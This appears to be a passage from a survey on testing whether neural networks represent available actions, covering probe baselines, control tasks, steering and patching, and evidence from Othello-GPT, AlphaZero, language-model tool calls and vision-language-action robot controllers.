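Even with the right labels, a high score can be misleading, because the probe may itself work out the available moves from any activations that preserve an image of the maze, just as it could from the positions of chess pieces. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them.

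A probe shows even less if the input lists the available actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model playing tic-tac-toe was given the legal moves in its prompt. A probe could have recovered them just by detecting which moves the prompt mentioned. Without the list, the model's average return after training was 0.45 instead of 0.75, which suggests that it had trouble working out the legal moves.

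Researchers can address this by training *baseline probes* of the same kind on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network. If the probe of the trained network does much better than these baselines, training has probably made the information easier to extract. Bush and colleagues, for example, compared their probes of a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with probes of the raw board.

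Hewitt and Liang show how a baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's accuracy. They trained linear probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes were right 97.2% of the time on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. But a probe of an untrained network that received the same basic word vectors as ELMo was right 96.3% of the time.

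### Control tasks and small probes

A probe with several layers may itself compute information that the researcher believes the network represents. Researchers first used non-linear probes to recover the board state from Othello-GPT, a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these probes might have computed the board state themselves. Linear probes later succeeded too, but only when researchers labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So a failed linear probe can mean that the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. In a maze, whether researchers label a move "left" or "west" might matter in a similar way.

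Hewitt and Liang propose *control tasks* to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of English predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

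On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe scored 97.2% at identifying parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, which required memorising meaningless labels, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

A probe with ten hidden units instead of 1,000 was still 97.2% accurate, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way of constraining probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity. ELMo's second layer had barely beaten the untrained network on accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained network, so its probe seemed to rely less on recognising individual words.

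A control task for the maze would give each square a random set of "available" moves and keep it the same on every visit. If a probe learned these sets as easily as the real ones, it might be identifying the square and using memorised answers. A board-game probe could also rely on how far the game has progressed, which often affects which moves are legal. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where the labels depended partly on each activation's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in the chain. A probe that uses only the position does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 of the paper's main probes did better on the real labels.

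*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts to extract information from a language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing from the network.

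### When most actions are unavailable

In Emami and colleagues' data, often more than 90% of the possible actions were invalid. A probe that always answered "invalid" would have been right more than 90% of the time without finding a single option. They therefore used the F1 score for valid actions, which combines precision (the share of actions classified as valid that really are) with recall (the share of valid actions that the probe finds):

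F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 actions are valid and a probe labels all of them invalid. Its accuracy is 90%, but its F1 is 0 for valid actions and 0.95 for invalid ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47. A macro F1 of 0.5 is therefore hardly better here than the score of this trivial probe, and researchers should report that baseline. If some moves are rarely available, reporting a score for each move also helps.

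### Disabling one action

In ordinary mazes, a move is available exactly when no wall blocks it. A probe for "left is available" may therefore be detecting "there is no wall on the left", which is a fact about the scene and need not involve actions. To test which of these the probe detects, a researcher can keep the scene fixed and disable one action. For example, the maze could stay the same while a light at the edge of the image indicates that the control for moving left does not work, provided the network has already learned what the light means. With a language model that receives a list of legal moves, the researcher could delete one move from the list and leave the board unchanged.

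The probe should be trained only on ordinary mazes, so that it cannot learn what the light means. If its probability for left still drops when the light comes on, the network has probably combined the light with the scene to compute which actions are available. A probe trained the same way on the raw image should still classify left as available.

The researcher also records whether the network still tries to go left:

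| Does the probe still classify left as available? | Does the network still try to go left? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The network represents the loss of the option and may be using that information |
| No | Yes | The network represents the loss, but this has no effect on its choice |
| Yes | No | The probe detects walls, or the network represents the loss somewhere else |
| Yes | Yes | The network has not registered the change |

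Disabling down, the move the agent could have made but didn't, is also a useful test. Down should disappear from the decoded options, while the agent should still go left. This would be evidence that the network represents a move the agent doesn't make. The agent's behaviour alone could not provide that evidence.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding warns that even when two inputs differ in only one property, a network may not represent everything else about them in the same way. For example, the light might make the agent more hesitant in general. A second light that disables nothing would help to check for this. Even if the decoded options and the behaviour change together, the light could be affecting each separately. To find out whether one affects the other, researchers have to change the activations.

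### Steering and patching

*Steering* adds a vector v to the activations while the network is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. Researchers often take v from a probe's weights. In the maze example, subtracting 2 × w_left from h gives (2, 1, −1), which lowers the probe's probability for left from 0.88 to 0.12. If the network uses the information the probe reads, it should now avoid going left, even though the maze has not changed.

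But the same change also raises the probability for right from 0.27 to 0.95 and lowers the probability for down from 0.92 to 0.62. If the agent now walks into the wall on its right, we can't tell whether it does so because left seems closed or because right seems open. No change to h could avoid this problem in this example, because w_left and w_right point in exactly opposite directions. When h has thousands of numbers, it is usually easier to change one estimate while keeping the others nearly the same.

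*Patching* copies activations from one run of the network into another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this an *interchange intervention*. Patching uses activations the network really produces, whereas steering can create a pattern that never occurs naturally. However, patching copies everything at that layer, including information about where the goal is and how the maze looks. The disabled-action experiment suits patching because the scene is the same in both runs. A researcher can copy activations from the run with the light on into the run with it off and see whether the agent stops going left.

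These experiments are necessary because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. When Emami and colleagues trained models on optimal plans, their probes separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly. Yet those models ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in only about 9% of test plans, compared with about 81% for models trained on random sequences of valid actions. The models trained on optimal plans may not have used the information, or they may have used it to rule out invalid actions and then given almost all the probability to a single valid one. Emami and colleagues did no interventions, so their results don't show which happened.

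### When a component represents something

Harding combines decoding and intervention in three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property.

She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition, and describes a test for each.

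A successful probe is enough for Information. The amount of information that h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's expected loss can never be lower than H(Z | h), so it sets a minimum for the information. If left is open half the time, H(Z) is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the maze example. A probe with an average loss of 0.13 for left would show that the activations carry at least 0.56 of this.

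To test for Use, a researcher erases the information and checks whether the system does worse. One way is to train a linear probe, remove the part of the activations it relies on, and repeat with new probes until linear probes no longer work. Some of the information may survive in a form that a non-linear probe can still decode. The erasure should leave other information intact, and performance should fall in the expected way. An agent that no longer represents which moves are open should bump into walls. If it loses track of the goal instead, the erasure has probably damaged something else. The researcher can also remove a random part of the activations of the same size to measure how much damage erasure does in general.

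To test for Misrepresentation, the researcher looks for a case where the network fails, corrects the activations and checks whether the network does better. Suppose the agent keeps walking into a glass wall, and the probe classifies the move as available. If changing the activations to represent the move as unavailable makes the agent go round the wall, a false representation of its options explains the failure.

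Geiger and colleagues point out that a network that makes a mistake on one input can be described as following a simple rule badly or a slightly different rule perfectly. The agent may misrepresent the move through the glass as available, or it may only ever have represented whether there is a *visible* wall, and done so correctly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may be the better explanation if it leads to better predictions, or if the larger system treats the deviation as an error and tends to correct it. In the maze, it would help to see whether the agent's activations change after it hits the glass. A representation of visible walls should stay the same, while a representation of available moves should change.

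### How much freedom to allow in matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can use a framework called *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, such as Salamon's Could/Would/Should algorithm. They look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that the corresponding change to the activations affects the network's output. For example, if the algorithm would go down once "left is open" becomes false, then the network should go down after the corresponding change to its activations.

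Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that for any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, some map will match the two. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every possible output.

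Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With non-linear maps, even language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once a model was fully trained. The non-linear maps did badly on test sentences with names that had not occurred in training. Much of their success was therefore probably memorisation.

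A researcher with a flexible enough map could therefore "find" such an algorithm in an untrained network. This is the pebble problem again, except that the alternatives are now in the map instead of the observer's head. Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but a linear map may miss information that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks. Testing on untrained networks and on new kinds of situation at least makes false findings easier to spot.

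Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a network in which one direction in the activations reflects a property of the input and another changes the output, but the network itself doesn't connect the two. A linear map can connect them, so that swapping the property appears to control the output. They used such a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the language model Pythia-1b preferred a singular or a plural verb, although no rule of English links gender to verb number.

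They also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Changing two dimensions of its activations altered its answers as if those dimensions stored whether to carry a one. But erasing them lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them for addition.

The same could happen with a probe for options. One direction might reflect whether the left corridor is open, while another makes the agent go left. An experimenter who combined the two would seem to have found a representation of an option that guides the agent's choice. Erasing the first direction would help test this. If the agent still avoids walls as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on that direction, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

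## Knowing which actions are available: board games and tool use

Othello-GPT is a small network that predicts Othello moves, and researchers can explain much of how it works out which moves are legal. Changing the activations it uses for this also changes its output. But it is hard to describe Othello-GPT as an agent, so it is a good test of whether representing available actions is enough for goal-directedness.

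### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares across the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play, and the network had to predict the next square. The training data didn't include the board or which squares are next to each other. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that opened on C5 (one of the four possible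 first moves), still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained non-linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. They then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. If the altered board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

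Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, introduced the "mine" and "yours" labels, which raised the accuracy of linear probes from about 75% to 99.6%. With these labels, they could change a disc's colour by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors.

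### From the board to the legal moves

These experiments decode the state of the board, and the legal moves can be worked out from it. To show that the network represents the moves themselves, researchers had to examine how it gets from its representation of the board to its output.

In Othello, any of 15 to 18 patterns of discs can make a move on a given square legal, for example a diagonal of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the end. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found 610 neurons, the single units within a layer, that were each active almost exactly when one of a few of these patterns was present. All of a neuron's patterns made the same move legal. Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and barely affected the other moves. In the last layer, similar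 neurons suppressed their moves, and switching them off raised the probability by 15%.

The "heuristics" are local rules that are often, but not always, right. For example, after a move at A4, if B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. If B4 or C4 actually belongs to the other player, later layers have to correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues thought the network was probably just a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contained a compact algorithm. A commenter questioned this contrast, pointing out that an ordinary program that finds legal moves with a few loops also performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If those checks ran in parallel, nobody could see the loops. Either kind of process can work out which moves are available, so the disagreement matters little for the question of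 options.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, came close to removing a single option. They could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well from the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about the board. They then switched off the neurons that responded to one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same square legal. The effect is selective but far from complete, so the network probably has other ways of finding legal moves. The neurons also resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, because the same activity marks a move as legal and makes the network more likely to output it.

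A more direct approach is to train a probe for legality itself. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, did this with pairs of games that were identical until one continued with a legal move and the other with an illegal one. A linear probe distinguished the two with 89% accuracy. But Cao and colleagues recorded the activations after the network had processed the move, so their result has the same limitation as Emami and colleagues' probes of block-stacking plans. The pattern neurons are better evidence that the network represents the alternatives beforehand, because they are active before the next move arrives.

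Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board state. By then few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so shortcuts may be enough to predict legal moves without the full board. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, which suggests that it uses both the board and shortcuts.

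### Boards with the same legal moves

A network that organises what it has learned around available moves might treat different boards as the same if they allow the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by training Othello networks on a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 labelled examples and recorded the labels it gave to other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that used the board to generalise should give the same label to two games that reached the same board, but should not consistently do so when the boards differed.

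Vafa and colleagues scored how well each network told different boards apart, with 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative network. A transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.625 when the boards had different legal moves but only 0.458 when they had the same ones. The other four types of network also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

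Vafa and colleagues present these results as evidence that the networks had not properly learned the world of Othello. The results are encouraging for the proposal about options, since they suggest that the network relies more on the available moves than on the full position. However, the labelling test used only the first ten moves of games, and learning to predict moves clearly taught the transformer something about the board. It correctly judged which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started the task untrained.

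A more favourable re-examination, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025), tested seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The two sets of results are compatible, because a network's activations can contain the whole board even if the network relies mainly on which moves are legal when it learns something new.

### Why representing legal moves is not enough

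Othello-GPT meets the standard for represented options set out earlier. Its activations distinguish available from unavailable moves before the output, and changing them changes what it predicts. But its training explains this without any reference to goals. Suppose K moves are legal and each is equally likely to come next. If the network gives move m the probability p(m), its average loss is

L = −(1/K) × Σ log p(m)

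where the sum runs over the legal moves. The loss is lowest when every legal move has probability 1/K and every illegal move has probability 0, so the network can't do well without working out which moves are legal.

With ten legal moves, the lowest possible loss is 2.30. If one of the ten would win the game, and a network gave it a probability of 0.5 and shared the rest equally among the other nine, the loss would rise to 2.67. Training therefore discourages the network from favouring good moves over bad ones, and doesn't encourage it to evaluate its options. A move is selected only when someone draws one at random from the network's output. Connecting the network to a real board would let it play, but its activations would be the same as before and it would play at random.

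The same applies to any network trained to predict what agents do. A network that predicts traffic would benefit from representing which turns are open to each car, but it would not be trying to drive anywhere. Options represented in such a network are evidence about the agents in its data, and it may not represent any options of its own.

One could object that Othello-GPT has the goal of making legal moves, and it would score well for that goal on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. But that measure depends only on behaviour, so the network's representations of the available moves would add nothing to the case for calling it goal-directed.

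### Whose options, and what they are for

A defender of the proposal could require that the network mark the options as *its own*. Othello-GPT's "mine" label doesn't meet this requirement, because it refers to whichever player moves next. The network predicts both players' moves, so the same discs are "mine" at one step and "yours" at the next.

This requirement would also exclude some better candidates for agency. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network always receives the board from the point of view of the player about to move, so it has no permanent side either. Ownership is more useful for a system with a fixed role. If a language model reads a story about a burglar while managing someone's email, researchers would want to distinguish the burglar's options from the model's.

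Another possible requirement is that the network uses its representation of the options to choose between them. Othello-GPT's representation of legal moves affects its output, but the effect doesn't depend on how the moves compare, so an effect alone can't be enough. Researchers could test for this dependence with pairs of positions that have the same legal moves but different best moves. A network trying to win should change its probabilities between the two positions, whereas Othello-GPT's should stay roughly equal.

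An imitator of good players could pass that test too. Li and colleagues trained a second version of Othello-GPT on championship games, whose players were presumably trying to win. They measured how much changing each square in the network's representation of the board affected its top prediction. In the version trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. In the championship version, many others mattered as well, which suggests that it had learned something about which legal moves are good. But if the rules changed so that the player with the fewest discs won, it would presumably go on predicting the moves that used to win. It would count as choosing moves for the sake of an outcome only if its preferences among moves changed when that outcome changed.

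### Available moves in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each conceivable chess move and an estimate of who will win, and a separate tree search uses both to choose a move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search. They trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations, using positions from 100,000 recorded games. As baselines, they trained probes to predict the same concepts from the raw input and to predict random numbers from the activations.

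One of the concepts was *mobility*, a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. Two positions with entirely different legal moves can have the same mobility, so the score doesn't identify which moves are available. More specific probes predicted whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Their accuracy rose over successive layers of the trained network, which McGrath and colleagues interpret as the network gradually computing the possible moves.

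The network's design helps explain the gradual rise. Each step of its computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it needs several layers to follow a bishop's path across the board. It could represent short captures in early layers, but long ones only in later layers. Some information, including an overall score for threats, peaked in an early layer and then became harder to decode, so a researcher who probed only the last layer could have missed it.

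The opponent's threats of checkmate can be decoded even though those moves are not available to the player about to move. As in Othello-GPT, representing a move doesn't make it the system's own option. McGrath and colleagues also found that mobility became an important predictor of the network's estimate of who would win only relatively late in training. At first, the estimate depended mainly on the pieces each side had. This connects the options to an evaluation of the whole position, not to a comparison between moves.

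The AlphaZero evidence is purely correlational because McGrath and colleagues did no interventions. They point out that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. Altering whether a queen can be captured, for example, may also alter whether a king is in check. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did test whether a different chess network relies on representations of future moves, but that concerns the consequences of actions more than which actions are available. The AlphaZero probes suggest that a system trained to win represents possible moves, but Othello-GPT also represents them and was not trained to win, so the probes can't distinguish the two systems.

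### Which tools can a language model call?

A language model that works as an agent acts partly by calling *tools*, such as programs that search the web or send an email. Developers usually describe the tools in the prompt, and they can add, remove or forbid one without changing the model's weights. Models sometimes call tools that don't exist. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether models' activations encode which tools are available. The closest experiments test whether activations reveal that a tool call is *wrong*.

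Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained small non-linear classifiers on the last-layer activations of three language models to detect incorrect tool calls. The classifiers were 86% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B and about 74% accurate for the other two models. Running each model several times and checking whether its calls agreed was more accurate, at around 94%, but took more computation. Healy and colleagues list calls to non-existent tools as one type of error, but they gave the same label to every call that differed from the reference answer, whether the model had invented a tool, picked the wrong one or filled in a wrong number. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the activations encode which tools exist.

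*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 models and separates the types of error, although it puts invented tools in the same category as invented parameters. Its linear probes used activations from the last token of each finished call. For most models, a probe gave a randomly chosen wrong call a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one more than 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A simpler baseline, which treated calls the model had assigned low probability as likely errors, averaged 62% for models with about 8 billion parameters and 80% for those with 70 billion.

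They also trained probes on some types of error, such as wrong values and missing parameters, and tested them on others, including invented tool names. Many of these probes still scored above 75%. This makes them useful for catching unforeseen errors, but weaker evidence that the model represents its options. A probe that detects invented tools after training only on wrong values is probably detecting a general sign that something is wrong with the call, which the model may produce without representing which tools it has.

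Both experiments also recorded activations while the model was writing a call or after it had finished. A probe for available tools would need activations from before the model names one, taken from prompts that make the same request but differ in whether a single tool is available. Deleting the tool from one prompt would make the test too easy, because the probe could detect the missing name. A better comparison would name the tool in both prompts but permit it in only one, with varied wording so that the probe can't rely on a single phrase. If the model then called a forbidden tool, the probe could help show whether it had wrongly represented the tool as available or had represented the restriction correctly and called the tool anyway.

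## Affordances in vision and robot-control networks

Unlike legal moves in Othello or the tools a language model can call, the actions available to a body moving through the world aren't specified by a set of rules or a list. Whether an animal can fit through a gap in a fence depends on how wide the animal is, which is why Gibson defined affordances relative to a particular animal. Affordances are therefore harder to label than legal moves, and researchers who look for them in vision networks have mostly got their labels by asking people.

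### Which movements a scene allows

In *Humans and CNNs see differently*, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built outdoor scenes. They recruited 152 people online to label the movements each scene allowed (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing), as well as its objects, materials, general properties and type of place. About 22 people gave each kind of label for each photograph. Twelve volunteers then looked at 90 of the photographs in an MRI scanner, and Bartnik and Groen ran the same 90 through three vision networks trained to classify types of place.

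Labels, brain scans and activations come in different units, so the comparison needs an intermediate step called *representational similarity analysis*. For each pair of photographs i and j, it computes a distance:

D(i, j) = 1 − correlation(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers representing photograph i. For the movement labels, it gives the share of people who chose each movement. Suppose the shares, in the order above, are (0.1, 0, 0, 0.9, 0.8, 0) for a lake, (0.2, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0) for a river and (0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) for a road. The lake is then 0.03 from the river and 1.69 from the road. Ninety photographs give 4,005 such distances. A brain region or network layer matches people's judgements to the extent that photographs far apart in its responses are also far apart in the labels.

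The movement labels correlated with the other kinds of label at only 0.30 on average, while the other kinds correlated with one another at 0.61. Knowing what is in a scene therefore only partly predicts what people think they could do there. Activity in all three brain regions studied, which respond strongly to scenes, matched the movement labels better than any other kind. But each network, even at its best layer, matched the movement labels much less well than the other labels.

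The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025), found that the brain's representation of affordances did not depend on the task people were doing in the scanner. It also tested networks trained on a wider range of visual tasks, and these too matched affordances less well than objects. Training networks directly on the movement labels improved the match with people's judgements, as did using numerical representations of language about affordances, but no network matched people fully. GPT-4 also did worse than people at judging possible actions, according to the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), although newer models may do better.

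Iris Groen, who led the research, suggests that people connect what they see with their experience of the physical world, which AI models cannot do because they exist only in a computer. This may explain part of the gap, but training on movement labels narrowed it without giving any network a body, so some of it probably comes from what the networks had learned to do.

A linear probe can also succeed on a layer with a low similarity score. The score is based on distances that depend on everything that varies in the layer, and in a network trained to tell kitchens from beaches, most of that variation has little to do with movement. One direction in the activations could still separate walkable scenes from the rest, and a linear probe would find it even though it barely affects the score.

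A probe might find that a network that classifies photographs encodes that a path is walkable. This would be a fact about human bodies, since the network cannot walk and can only output a label such as "footpath". If it learned this from people's answers, the "options" it encodes belong to those people, much as the legal moves in Othello-GPT belong to the players.

The volunteers in the scanner could not swim or cycle either, since they were lying still. Their brains registered affordances, meaning what a body like theirs could do in the scene, even though those actions were not options for them at the time.

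### From camera image to motor command

Many recent robot controllers are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some also take in the robot's state, such as its joint angles and gripper position. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes how separate encoders convert each input into tokens, which a transformer then combines.

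OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, joins a vision encoder to the language model Llama 2. At each step it outputs seven numbers, which specify how to move and turn the robot's hand and whether to open or close the gripper. A language model can only output tokens, so the designers of such models use some rarely used ones as *action tokens* and decode them into control signals. Newer models such as π0.5 instead have a second network, the *action expert*, which takes the vision-language model's activations as input and generates a sequence of movements.

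OpenVLA learned by imitating nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a special case of reinforcement learning. However, the training rewards the network only for matching the demonstrator, not for completing a task such as getting a bowl onto a plate. OpenVLA would be a doubtful case of agency on Butlin's account, which treats reinforcement learning, but not supervised learning, as producing agents.

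Robots also complicate the idea of an available action. A chess player cannot legally move a bishop through a pawn, but a robot can send almost any motor command at any time. *Inference of Affordances and Active Motor Control in Simulated Agents* (Scholz, Otte and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an affordance as anything in the environment that locally changes the effects of an agent's actions. In the paper's example, you can sit down without a chair, but the effect is different. This definition makes it hard to separate options from consequences. "Grasp the bowl" is available to a robot if closing the gripper now would leave it holding the bowl, so a researcher would have to try the movement in a simulator to label it.

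### Probing OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, used ten simulated tasks in which a robot arm picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. They recorded five successful runs of each task and trained linear probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA's language model. At each layer, one probe predicted the state of the objects, such as whether the bowl was on the plate, and another predicted the state of the action, meaning which object the robot was holding and which it should move towards next. They trained and tested the probes on different runs.

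The probes were more than 90% accurate at most layers. Lu and colleagues had expected object states to appear in earlier layers than action states, but found no such pattern. They suggest that the task was too easy. Apart from the two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten tasks. The destination was always the plate, so once the robot held a bowl, its next action was always to move towards the plate.

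Unbalanced labels also make the accuracy figure less informative. Lu and colleagues removed labels that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames but did not balance the rest, so a probe that always answered "false" would still score well on labels that were rarely true. They also reported no baseline from an untrained network.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that OpenVLA represents its options. "Should move towards the bowl" describes what the robot should do next, and "holding the bowl" describes what it has already done. A probe for options would need a label for every object the arm could grasp from its current position, including objects the robot was not asked to pick up.

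Molinari and colleagues looked for consequences. They converted each camera image into a vector e, an *embedding*, and averaged it over the parts of the image. Their probes used OpenVLA's activations at time t to predict how the embedding would change over the next K steps:

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

Predicting the change is harder than predicting the next image, because the next image looks almost the same as the current one. The probes were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average change. On new data, the best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 thirty steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks. They beat baseline probes trained on the current embedding alone in every comparison. Probes of an early version of OpenVLA beat the baseline less consistently, so further training may have added some of this information.

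Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model. A simpler explanation is that the activations encode the robot's next movement, while the embedding of the current image does not. If a probe can decode from the activations that the arm is about to swing left, the probe can learn during its own training that the arm will soon appear further left in the image. It would then beat the baseline even if OpenVLA represented nothing about the effects of its movements.

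The data cannot rule this out, because they include only the movements OpenVLA made. A transition model would also predict the results of movements it didn't make, such as swinging the arm right. Molinari and colleagues also did no interventions, which they attribute to the averaging.

Averaging can also remove information that a robot needs. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced activations in π0.5 with reconstructions made from an average over its 50 action tokens. The reconstructions captured more than 95% of the variance, yet the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The share of variance captured is therefore a poor guide to whether a representation contains what the robot needs to act.

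### Steering robot arms

Interventions can at least show which activations affect movement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) first identified the tokens that individual neurons promote. Many neurons still promoted groups of related words, even though the models now output only movements. The researchers then selected neurons associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and held their activity at a fixed value while the model ran.

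In simulation, activating "fast" neurons in OpenVLA moved the robot's hand an average of 28% further per step than activating "slow" ones. Häon and colleagues then tested π0-FAST, a related model, on a real arm that lifted a toy penguin into a basket. Activating "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and had more effect than adding the word "low" to the prompt. Activating randomly chosen neurons made little difference. But activating "high" neurons didn't raise the path above normal, and in a similar task activating "fast" neurons didn't increase the speed.

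These neurons affect how the robot carries out an action, not which action it chooses. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses linear probes to read features of behaviour, including the type of grasp and the object the robot picks up, and adds vectors to the activations to change those features. According to Grant and colleagues, this method changed which object π0.5 chose. Such a result shows that the activations influence selection, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the other objects as alternatives before the intervention.

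Grant and colleagues tested what late activations in vision-language-action models represent. They recorded π0.5 doing one task, then copied activations from the last two layers of its action expert into a run with a different scene and instruction. If those activations represented "pick up the cup", the robot should have looked for a cup in the new scene. Instead, it followed the movements of the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6%. The effect was much weaker in two of the other four models they tested.

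They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The arm switched to the copied task in 44 of 52 trials, compared with 1 of 48 when they added a random vector of the same size. Then they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position, where it closed on empty air or picked up whatever was there.

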